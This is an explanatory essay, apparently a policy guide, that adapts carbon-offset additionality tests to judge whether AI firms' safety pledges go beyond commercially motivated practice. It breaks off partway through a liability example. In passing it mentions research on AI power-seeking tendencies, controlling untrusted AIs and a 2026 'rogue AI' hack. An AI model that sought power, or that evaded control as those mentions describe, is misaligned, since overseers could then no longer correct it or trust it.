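# How to tell whether AI safety measures go beyond what firms would do for commercial reasons

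## Additionality and the two tests borrowed from carbon markets

An action has additionality if it would not have happened without the pledge, payment or agreement credited with it. The term comes from carbon offset markets, where a buyer pays for a cut in greenhouse gas emissions and needs to know that the seller would not have made the cut anyway. The same question arises for the safety measures that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) promise to governments. Suppose a laboratory pledges to red-team its models before release, meaning that staff or outsiders will deliberately try to make each model behave harmfully so that engineers can fix the faults. The laboratory keeps its pledge, but the red-teaming lacks additionality because customers had been complaining about these faults, managers had already set aside the time, and the work would have gone ahead anyway.

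To check compliance, an observer compares what a firm did with what it promised. To check additionality, the observer compares what the firm did with the no-pledge scenario, the best available estimate of what it would have done had it promised nothing. A firm can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a laboratory that would red-team each model for 400 hours anyway might pledge 300 hours and spend 400. It complies fully, but its pledge adds no testing. Another laboratory that would otherwise do no red-teaming might pledge 300 hours per model and spend 150. It does only half of what it promised, but its pledge adds 150 hours of testing per model.

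A firm that writes its own pledge has good reason to promise what it already plans to do, since that requires no change and carries little risk of public failure. An assessor should therefore expect a spotless record both from a pledge that had no effect and from a demanding pledge that the firm kept, and cannot distinguish the two from the record alone. This does not imply bad faith, and a pledge that adds nothing today may still make a practice harder to drop later.

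### The measures and the pledges

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers against an AI model. They might try to get it to give instructions for making a weapon or leak a user's data. The developer then retrains the model or adds filters. In the same sessions, testers find both dangers to the public and defects that would lose the firm customers, so the commercial part of the work is hard to separate from the rest.

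Security hardening covers measures that make it harder to steal a model or break into the systems that hold it. The most important thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove the developer's safeguards. A firm might limit which employees can reach the weights, watch for large transfers of data out of its network, and vet staff who could be bribed or threatened. Rival companies might want the weights as well as terrorists, so a firm has a commercial reason to protect them even if it has made no safety pledge.

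Staged release means giving a model first to a few users, or in a restricted form, and widening access later. One common restriction is a deployment classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Holding a product back reduces sales, but it also benefits the firm commercially by giving it time to find embarrassing faults before many people see them.

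Most of the promises an assessor will meet come from two sets of pledges. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, summarized at the time in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust, included red-teaming by insiders and outsiders. They also included protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, as TAG Alliances' *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments from AI Companies* records. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which already included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies later kept the commitments to very different degrees.

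The text of the 2023 commitments supplies a commercial motive for two of the three measures. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies understood that "robust red-teaming is essential for building successful products", a reason listed ahead of public confidence and national security. The companies also agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property, as the trade association CDIA noted, and firms protect intellectual property out of self-interest. The companies might have done less without the commitments, but it would be wrong to assume a no-pledge scenario in which they did nothing.

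At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories, including all seven of the White House companies and nine others, such as Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, xAI and Zhipu.ai; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added further names by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The central promise, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, was that each company would set thresholds in its framework beyond which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.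 This is stronger than a promise to test models, because keeping it could mean giving up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough may never have to give up a product.

### How offset markets test a project

The two tests come from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol's offset scheme, which let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to buyers in richer countries. Before applying either test, a project's developer must list realistic alternatives to the project and rule out any that are illegal. If this leaves only the project itself, because the law in practice already requires it, the project is not additional.

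The investment test asks whether the project would pay for itself without the credits. The UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) gives it three forms:

- **Simple cost analysis** is for projects that bring in no money apart from the credits. A landfill owner who burns off escaping methane earns nothing by it, so it is enough to document the cost and show that some alternative is cheaper.
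- **Investment comparison analysis** sets the project against its alternatives on one financial measure, such as net present value, rate of return or cost per unit of output. If a cement maker can fire its kilns with rice husks at $42 per tonne of output, or with coal at $40, coal is the more attractive choice and the husks pass the test.
- **Benchmark analysis** sets the project's return against the return that investors would require, for example the government bond rate plus a premium for risk. A kiln conversion that yields 8 percent a year against a benchmark of 11 percent is one that no ordinary investor would fund.

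In the second and third forms, the analyst leaves out income from the credits to see what would happen without them, then varies the main assumptions. If a plausible rise in the price of coal raises the cost of the coal-fired kiln to $43 per tonne, the husks become the cheaper fuel and the case for additionality fails. The analyst should use figures that are standard for the market, not one owner's expectations, unless only one firm could carry out the project. Most AI safety measures fall under that exception, because only the developer can decide how to test or guard its own unreleased model.

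The common-practice test is a check on the investment test, because profit calculations are easy to skew and what other firms do is harder to misrepresent. UNFCCC's 2004 *Draft consolidated tools for demonstration of additionality* reasoned that if similar projects are widespread, this casts doubt on the claim that the proposed one is unprofitable. The developer could answer only by pointing to an essential distinction, such as a subsidy that the earlier projects had received and the new one could not.

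Later versions of the test put a number on it. Under the UNFCCC's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality*, in its version of March 2012, the analyst computes

F = 1 − Ndiff / Nall

Nall is the number of comparable plants in the area, which is normally the whole host country. A plant is comparable if it delivers the same output as the project, at between half and one and a half times its scale, and began commercial operation before the project started. Ndiff is the number of comparable plants that use a different technology from the project's, so Nall − Ndiff is the number that use a similar one. F is the share of comparable plants that use a similar technology. The project counts as common practice, and so as not additional, only if F is greater than 0.2 and Nall − Ndiff is greater than 3.

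Suppose the cement maker's country has 20 comparable plants, of which six burn rice husks and 14 burn something else. F is then 1 − 14/20, or 0.3. Both conditions hold, so burning husks is common practice, regardless of what the maker's spreadsheet shows about the price of coal. If there were only 10 comparable plants and three burned husks, F would still be 0.3, but three plants are too few to make the practice common, so the project would pass.

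The analyst must also exclude any plant already registered for credits or under review for them. If four of the six husk-burning plants in the larger country are registered, Nall falls to 16 while Ndiff stays at 14. F drops to 0.125, two similar plants remain, and the verdict is reversed. The offset certifier Gold Standard has a similar rule in its *Common Practice Analysis* (2025), so that the result "reflects autonomous market adoption", since a plant that needed credits is no evidence that others would manage without them. But the exclusion can also hide real change in the market, because credits may make a technology familiar and cheap enough to spread without them. International Rivers, in its *Comments to the CDM Executive Board on First-of-its-Kind Analysis and Common Practice*, wanted credited projects to be counted after three years of full operation.

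The successor scheme under the Paris Agreement adopted its own version of the common practice test in October 2025. Under UNFCCC's *Common practice analysis*, F is still the share of similar activities, by number or capacity, but each project type has its own threshold. The suggested level is about 3 percent of everything installed or 10 percent of recent uptake. These thresholds are capped at 16 and 20 percent respectively, with higher caps for the poorest countries and small island states. Developers may leave a credited project out of the count only if it registered within the past five years or credits are its sole source of income.

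### How AI pledges differ from offsets

In a carbon market, the buyer uses a credit to justify its own emissions, so a credit for a cut that would have happened anyway leaves the atmosphere worse off. An AI company's safety pledge produces no credit to sell, so an empty pledge does no such direct damage. The harm comes if governments accept it in place of something stronger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains that the White House commitments were to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A company that hopes to delay such regulation has a motive to make a modest pledge look like a large one.

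The lack of a credit also makes returns harder to calculate. An offset analyst can work out a project's return with and without credits, but an AI company's accounts don't separately record what a pledge brings in, which is mostly goodwill among officials and the public. Following the CDM's treatment of credit income, the assessor should count the private return on the measure itself, meaning the money it earns or saves the firm by making products better or lawsuits rarer, and leave out the goodwill earned by pledging it. If a firm red-teams only because the pledge earns it goodwill, the pledge made the difference, and an assessor who counted that goodwill as an ordinary commercial reason would wrongly conclude that the firm would have red-teamed without the pledge.

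Safety measures also come in degrees. The offset tests give a pass or a fail, although additionality varies even among carbon projects. *Investment Additionality in the CDM* found that in 26 percent of 222 registered projects, the credits raised the rate of return by less than two percentage points. The problem is sharper with AI because nearly every serious developer would do some testing and guard its weights to some extent, so the assessor has to judge how much more a firm does. If a firm pledges a red-teaming program that costs $5 million and would have spent $3.5 million anyway, the assessor has to judge the part of the program that the additional $1.5 million funds. The Paris scheme normally forbids that kind of division. Under UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, a developer must normally prove additionality for an activity as a whole, and may not treat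 the capture of landfill gas separately from its sale as energy. The rule stops developers from claiming credit for the unprofitable part of a profitable project. Assessors of AI pledges have to give up that protection, so they should be wary of a company that presents the costly part of a measure by itself when the whole measure is profitable.

A country may have dozens of cement plants, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and most of the best known have signed the Seoul commitments. If the assessor leaves out every firm that has pledged the measure, as the CDM rule would suggest, the peer group (the firms similar enough for their practice to show what the pledging firm would have done) may shrink to three or four. With three, no measure can count as common practice under the CDM formula, which requires more than three similar cases. The Paris version makes common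 practice too easy to find. It needs only three comparable cases, of which two must be similar, and in any group of ten or fewer, two adopters are enough to reach a threshold of 20 percent. One firm's decision can then change the result. The thresholds are therefore poor guides for AI, even where the idea behind them is sound.

In a small field, novelty is also a misleading sign of additionality. Under the 2012 UNFCCC tool, a project that is the first of its kind in a country counts as additional with no further test. But a leading AI developer is often the first to adopt a safety measure only because it is the first to have a model that needs it, and its commercial reasons for doing so may be as strong as any other firm's.

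Finally, AI companies seldom publish what a safety measure costs them, and they have no duty to show an assessor any internal memo arguing that it would pay for itself. An offset developer, by contrast, has to set out its prices, lifetimes and discount rate so that a reader can reproduce the result, and an outside auditor checks them. Under the Paris rules, the figures must also match what the developer showed its own managers and lenders when it decided to go ahead. An assessor of AI safety measures has to work from outside with ranges. A round of testing might cost $2 million to $6 million and avoid $1 million to $8 million in losses. These ranges overlap too much to show whether the testing would pay for itself, so the offset rule on varying the assumptions matters even more here than it does for cement projects.

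## Stating the measure and what would happen without the pledge

An assessor needs to know what a firm pledged to do before estimating what it would have done without the pledge, and many safety pledges are vague. At Seoul, for example, companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming" of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) for "severe and novel threats", according to the text the UK government announced. One firm could claim to have kept this promise by having an employee and a consultant test a model for an afternoon, and another by having a hundred specialists test it for two months. The first firm would probably have done its testing anyway, but the second might not have, so a single verdict on whether "red-teaming" goes beyond commercial practice is of little use.

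### Turning the promise into checkable measures

The assessor splits the promise into parts and attaches an amount to each. The parts are what the testers examine, for how long, with what access, who the testers are, and whether a bad result can stop a release. The Seoul wording settles almost none of this, so the details have to come from the firm's own policy or from questions to the firm. For a hypothetical developer, the red-teaming promise might become five measures:

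1. The developer tests every new frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tests the same version that it will release.
2. Testing lasts five weeks before each release, and the developer repeats it after any major change to the product.
3. Testers can use the model with its safeguards switched off.
4. An outside organization carries out at least two of the five weeks.
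5. The results go to a named executive, who must delay the release if the model crosses a danger threshold that the developer published beforehand.

An outsider with access to the records could mark each of these as kept or broken. It is easy to overlook which version is tested and how the results affect release. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the 2023 White House commitments did not specify how red-teaming results would affect a decision to deploy, or whether outside experts would test the model immediately before release or an earlier version that might still change.

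"For how long" also includes how often the measure is repeated. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing when a model outperforms the previous best model during training, and again after release if the developer adds tools such as web search or outsiders find new ways to draw out the model's abilities. Other vague phrases can be made specific in the same way. The Seoul companies agreed to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes specific things to disclose before training starts, including the model's expected dates, computing power and capability level.

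Splitting policies into parts also shows differences between firms that broad categories hide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies. All 12 described safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

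How far to split a measure depends on whether its parts affect each other. The Paris Agreement's rule against judging parts of an offset project separately exempts activities that can go ahead independently at one site without affecting each other. The UNFCCC gives the example of saving energy and removing nitrous oxide at the same nitric acid plant. By that standard, red-teaming a model and guarding its weights are separate measures, but the weeks of a single testing program are not, because the later weeks rely on equipment and staff training that the firm paid for at the start. An assessor can still ask how many weeks the pledge added, but has to handle the shared costs carefully.

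### Listing the alternatives

The next step is to list what the firm could realistically have done instead. Under the UNFCCC's 2012 tool for the CDM, the list had to include the same project without carbon credits and, where it applied, a continuation of the current situation. The options also had to suit the investor. A coal-fired power station might be a real alternative for a public utility, but not for a sugar factory. Likewise, a large technology company might realistically hire 50 biologists to test its models, while a start-up would not.

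For a safety pledge, the list should normally include doing nothing, doing a cheaper version, doing the same thing later, and doing the same thing privately. Suppose a developer pledges five weeks of testing for each model. The effect of the pledge depends on which alternative it replaced:

| Without the pledge, the developer would have done | The pledge adds |
|---|---|
| No testing | Five weeks per model |
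| Two weeks of testing | Three weeks per model |
| Two weeks for another year, then five | Three weeks per model for a year, then nothing |
| Five weeks, without announcing it | No testing, though the developer may find it harder to cut back later |

Usually, as in the second row, only part of a pledged measure is additional. If this developer tested each of its last few models for two weeks and nothing suggests that its plans were changing, two weeks is the natural no-pledge scenario and only the other three weeks need to be assessed. The investment test should then use the incremental cost, which is the cost of the pledged measure minus the cost of what the firm would have done anyway. If setting up the tests costs $200,000 and each week costs another $100,000, five weeks cost $700,000 and two weeks cost $400,000, so the incremental cost is $300,000. Attributing three-fifths of the total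 cost to the pledge would give $420,000, which is too much because the developer would have paid for the setup anyway.

If the evidence doesn't settle what the developer would have done without the pledge, the assessor can weight each possibility by its probability. Suppose that, for a model due this year, there is a 10 percent chance that the developer would have done no testing, a 60 percent chance of two weeks and a 30 percent chance of five unannounced weeks. On average it would have done 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.7 weeks, so a pledge of five weeks adds 2.3 weeks. The weights are judgments, and the assessor should publish them so that others can substitute their own.

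If a measure has several parts, an assessor using the CDM tool must list alternatives for each part separately and then combine them realistically. This stops the assessor from assuming that, without the pledge, the developer would have done the worst on every part. For example, a developer that would have used only its own staff might well have tested for longer, since staff cost less than contractors and already know the model.

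One of the Seoul pledges was to publish a safety framework, which some firms had already done. The UK government's press release applied this pledge only to companies that had not yet published one. Anthropic had issued the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The pledge therefore cannot explain why Anthropic first published a framework, although it might help explain why the company kept one or what later versions contained.

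### What the law already requires

Existing legal duties belong in the no-pledge scenario, because a firm has to meet them whether or not it makes a pledge. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to give them adequate cybersecurity. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. "No testing" is therefore no longer an alternative for such a model. If the other two alternatives in the weighted example keep their relative odds, the developer would have tested for 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 5 = 3 weeks on average, and the pledge adds two weeks instead of 2.3. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, has less effect on this calculation. It requires large frontier developers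 to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). But it lets companies design their own risk management practices (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026), and in November 2026 Moses found no rule setting a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A promise to publish a framework therefore adds little for a company that SB 53 covers, while a promise of five weeks' testing may add a good deal. Under the CDM tool, an illegal alternative could stay on the list if the authorities systematically failed to enforce the law and violations were widespread, and the same exception is sensible here.

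### Pledges made by states

A government can pledge something that its firms already do, and then report success without having changed anything. The assessor therefore needs to ask what the firms would do without the government's help or pressure, and what the government adds by funding, inspecting or compelling. The assessor also needs to ask what the government would have done without the pledge, since ministers may already have planned the same measures.

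Suppose a government pledges six weeks of testing for each leading model, four by the developer and two by state inspectors. Without the pledge, the developer would still have tested for four weeks, and the government had already budgeted for one week of inspection, so the pledge adds only one of the six weeks. If the developer would have tested for four and a half weeks but did less because it could rely on the extra inspectors, the pledge adds only half a week.

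In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes and research programs (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The pledge therefore covered work already under way. Britain had set up its institute in 2023, so the declaration cannot have caused that, though it may have encouraged the institute's growth.

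Britain's contribution looks substantial compared with having no institute. The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated 16 models in its first year. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is some evidence that state inspection goes beyond what developers do on their own, although a developer may have known about a gap and released the model anyway, and finding a gap improves safety only if someone then fixes it. The government also funds research on loss of control over AI through a program described in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

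The institute's early access to models depended on the developers' cooperation. In November 2023, four large developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so.

An assessor could credit any of this work to the Seoul Declaration only with evidence that the declaration led to a larger budget or better access than Britain had already planned. The offset certifier Gold Standard faced a similar problem with government climate policies. Its pilot tool, *Determining Additionality of a Policy*, counts a mandate as a policy only if it has enforceable consequences, and an incentive only if it has a reliable positive effect on the activities it promotes. A declaration of support meets neither condition, so the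 assessor should look for the budgets, inspections or laws that followed it.

### Common errors

An assessor who describes a measure too broadly can miss a real change. If the measure is just "red-teaming", a pledge to do five weeks of it appears to add nothing at a firm that already does two. A broad description can also give a firm credit for old work relabeled as a new safety program. An extremely narrow description doesn't help either, because almost any program is unique if the description includes the contractor's name and the exact number of testers. The useful details are those that affect the measure's cost or how well it works. Descriptions of the law need the same care. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI.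 A pledge to report every incident of that kind could therefore go beyond the law, even though both concern "incident reporting".

Another error is to let the pledging firm choose its own no-pledge scenario. The firm knows its plans best, but it also benefits from understating them. If the developer in the example claims that it would have done no testing, it can take credit for five weeks instead of three. The assessor should check this claim against the firm's record on several earlier models, in case it cut its testing shortly before making the pledge. Similarly, when a company used its own required rate of return as a benchmark, CDM rules made it show that it had used the same rate for similar past projects. The Paris rules also require more caution where uncertainty is greater. If the developer might plausibly have tested for two to four weeks without the pledge, a cautious assessor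 would credit the pledge with one week until better evidence appears.

Even a sound no-pledge scenario goes out of date. The Paris rules suggest limiting the life of some analyses to, for example, three years, which is far too long for AI. Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 in May, as METR's index shows. Laws are changing too. New York's frontier AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and state officials have already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require annual outside audits of whether large developers comply with its rules on safety frameworks, so a developer that pledges such audits in 2026 will be going beyond Illinois law only until then. Legal requirements can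 also shrink. A draft Senate bill would override state AI laws while creating new federal duties, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Competition can also reduce what a firm would do without the pledge. If it would have cut the developer's testing from two weeks to one, an unchanged pledge of five weeks now adds four weeks instead of three.

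An update to the no-pledge scenario can go wrong if the pledge itself has changed what the law requires. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. Once the developer writes five weeks of testing into that framework, those five weeks become a legal duty. An assessor who added this duty to the no-pledge scenario would wrongly conclude that the pledge adds nothing. The Paris rules avoid a similar circularity by disregarding laws that are formally implemented through the credit scheme. For SB 53, the assessor should include the duty to have a framework but leave out any terms that the developer added because of its pledge.

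## Estimating what customers, courts and insurers already reward

A developer's past practice is a good guide to testing it has done many times, but not to a measure that no firm has needed before, such as a safeguard against a danger that only the newest models pose. For such a measure, the assessor has to estimate directly how much the firm itself would gain. Most of that gain comes from customers who prefer a safer product, avoided lawsuits, and lower insurance premiums.

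These sums overlap, so adding them up can easily count the same dollar twice. If an insurer pays the damages after an accident, the firm gains from taking care through a lower premium, while the insurer saves on damages. A fall in the firm's share price already reflects the lost sales and lawsuits that investors expect, so it can serve as a check on the total but should not be added to it.

### Safety work that improves the product

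Firms have a commercial reason to do some safety research because it makes their models more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at doing what users ask. A firm that sells a chatbot would therefore use RLHF anyway, so a pledge to use it would add nothing.

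Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at how far research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI follows such incentives. They found 80 papers that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, and sorted them into areas. For each area, they asked whether the work would improve the company's reputation, help it meet present or future regulation, or make its products more useful.

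| Research area | Papers | Share | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% | Attracts researchers and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Opens up high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
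| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Supports claims of safety and helps satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Curbing them may make AI agents less capable |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Reduces false answers |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 2 | 3% | Pays off late, if at all |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Helps with privacy law and prevents embarrassing leaks |
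| Model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | May alarm the public and invite regulation |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Useful as agents spread, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Might let a firm deploy a model it does not fully trust |

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to do more in three of these areas: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A pledge to fund such work would be more likely than a pledge to improve RLHF to produce research the company would not have done anyway. But they deliberately left the values of a company's leaders and staff out of the analysis, and they noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms despite the weak incentives. A firm may do unprofitable safety work because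 its leaders care about it, so the fact that work is unprofitable does not prove that it depended on a pledge.

Commercial incentives also differ between measures in the same area of safety. A company gains from announcing that its model passed a safety evaluation, so it has a reason to run evaluations and to make them easy. A pledge to let outsiders choose the hardest tests may therefore add much more than a pledge to evaluate models, which the company might do anyway.

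Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They also searched the wider literature on generative AI for work on high-risk uses of deployed products, including medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers covered these subjects, against 6 percent of the universities'. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, almost as many as the universities' 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. This attention to accuracy seems consistent with the idea that companies address the harms their customers notice, even though the low share of work on high-risk uses seems to contradict it. On persuasion, flattery and similar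 behavior the companies published six papers, none of them about addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Publication counts also miss much of what firms do. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which companies use widely in their products. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* found a falling share of safety work in Anthropic's publications, but a reader pointed out that it had missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. The missing posts included work on a model organism, so Anthropic has kept working in at least one area that looked commercially unattractive in 2024.

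The neglected areas are also rare in research by people who have no product to sell. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, of which a language model classed 2,328 as safety research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed to only about a tenth of these safety papers. Interpretability was the subject of 657 of them, multi-agent safety of 45, control of nine and model organisms of five. Commercial incentives therefore can't fully explain the gaps, and an assessor should estimate the private return from what the work would do for the product rather than from the number of papers.

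### What buyers pay for

Business customers seem to value some kinds of safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and that safety was a persuasive selling point. An executive at the software company Salesforce said its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it toward Anthropic because they thought the model was more secure. But Kahn attributed Anthropic's success largely to better performance at tasks such as coding, and saw its high prices as a weakness. We therefore can't tell from the sales figures how much revenue came from safety.

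These customers also want only some kinds of safety. A bank worries that its chatbot will reveal company secrets or insult someone. Training a model to resist manipulation helps with this and also makes it harder to extract instructions for a bioweapon, so what the bank pays for gives the public some protection too. A filter aimed only at dangerous biology does nothing for the bank, and it could lose the developer sales if it also blocks legitimate work at a drug company.

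The assessor can estimate the reputational return from how many customers the measure keeps. Suppose a developer has $400 million a year in business revenue and loses 5 percent of it annually to rivals. If better red-teaming cut that loss to 4.5 percent, it would keep $2 million in revenue. If serving those customers costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue, the return is $1.2 million. If the cut could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percentage point, the return ranges from $240,000 to $2.4 million. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the size of that cut, the assessor should ask the firm for records of cancellations after earlier failures.

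Most of the available evidence on consumers comes from surveys. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 users in the United States and Britain, found that 84 percent of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but still used them every week. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* reported a survey by the AI company Pearl in which 42 percent of Generation Z and 61 percent of millennials said they would pay for better, more accurate answers. Both surveys come from companies with something to sell, and respondents who said they would pay didn't have to do so. Accuracy also benefits the customer who pays for it, unlike a refusal to help with a cyberattack, which benefits other people.

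Even buyers who want a safer product have trouble telling which one is safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argued that careful developers bear higher costs while careless ones can make similar claims more cheaply. It proposed independent audits with access to confidential information, which would give careful firms credible evidence to show customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability tests, but few publish results on tests of responsible behavior. If good safety scores won many sales, the firms that had them would probably advertise them. Such scores may win more sales as buyers become more demanding. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent in 2025.

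Stanford HAI also noted that improving safety can reduce accuracy. The assessor should subtract any sales lost because of a measure. For a deployment classifier, these include sales lost when it blocks harmless requests.

### How investors react

Researchers can use share prices to measure reputation in dollars. In an event study, they calculate the abnormal return, which is the difference between a company's actual share return around an event and the return they would have expected based on the wider market's return.

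Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, applied this method to US-listed companies around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when investors suddenly had to consider AI's dangers as well as its promise. They compared companies' ESG scores from before the release, which rate environmental, social and governance practices. After controlling for how much each company stood to gain from AI, they found that shares of low-scoring companies returned 4 percentage points less over two weeks than shares of high-scoring ones. The difference came mainly from the social part of the score, particularly privacy and data security.

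Investors punished poor risk management but barely rewarded excellence. Companies in the bottom fifth did 2.3 points worse than those in the middle fifth, and the differences among better companies were small and statistically insignificant. This fits the model that Ceccarelli and Wang used, in which the probability of an AI accident rises with (1 − s)², where s is the quality of a firm's risk management on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts that term by 0.28, but going from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts it by only 0.08. If developers' investors behave the same way, they give a firm little reward for managing risk better than its peers.

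That condition is very uncertain, because Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies in order to study firms that use AI, not those that develop it. They also found that an investor who bought shares in low-scoring companies with high exposure to AI, and bet against high-scoring companies with similar exposure, would have gained about 55 percent from January 2023 to December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as compensation for the risk of a disaster, but investors in the riskier companies profited as long as no disaster came.

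There is less evidence on actual AI failures. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21 percent, but for only five US firms. If four of them had lost 5 percent each, the fifth would have had to lose 85 percent, so one firm's collapse could account for most of the average.

Research on cyberattacks gives another reason not to rely on such figures. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) studied incidents at listed firms between 2012 and 2022, using three-day windows, and found abnormal returns similar to those in earlier research. When they corrected for wider swings in share prices during an incident and for the tendency of different companies' prices to move together, they found no statistically significant effect across the market (*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*).

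For AI developers, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 7 percent on February 8, 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a factual error. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting to the new competitor as much as to the mistake. A single day's fall is far too little evidence for valuing a safety measure.

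### What liability makes a firm do

In the standard economic model of liability, a firm spends on care until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected damages. Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the amount the firm would have to pay after an accident. The firm chooses x to minimize

x + p(x)L

The firm's own expected cost, x + p(x)L, is lowest when −p′(x)L = 1, meaning that one more dollar of care cuts expected payments by one dollar. The total cost to society is x + p(x)H, where H is the whole harm. The firm therefore spends the best amount for society on care if L equals H, and too little if L is smaller than H.

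L can fall short of H because the harm exceeds the firm's assets, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A firm with $150 million loses the same amount whether it causes $500 million of harm or $50 billion. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to the firm, for example when a fraudster has used several chatbots. And some victims can't sue, perhaps because they live in a country whose courts cannot reach the firm, or because each has lost too little to justify the cost of a lawyer.

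Suppose a developer's new model has an 8 percent chance of causing an accident that does $500 million of harm. Each round of testing costs $2 million and halves the remaining probability. The table shows how much each round saves, in millions of dollars.

| Round | Chance of accident afterward | Expected harm avoided | Saving to a firm with $150 million | Its saving if courts trace half of accidents |
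|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2% | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

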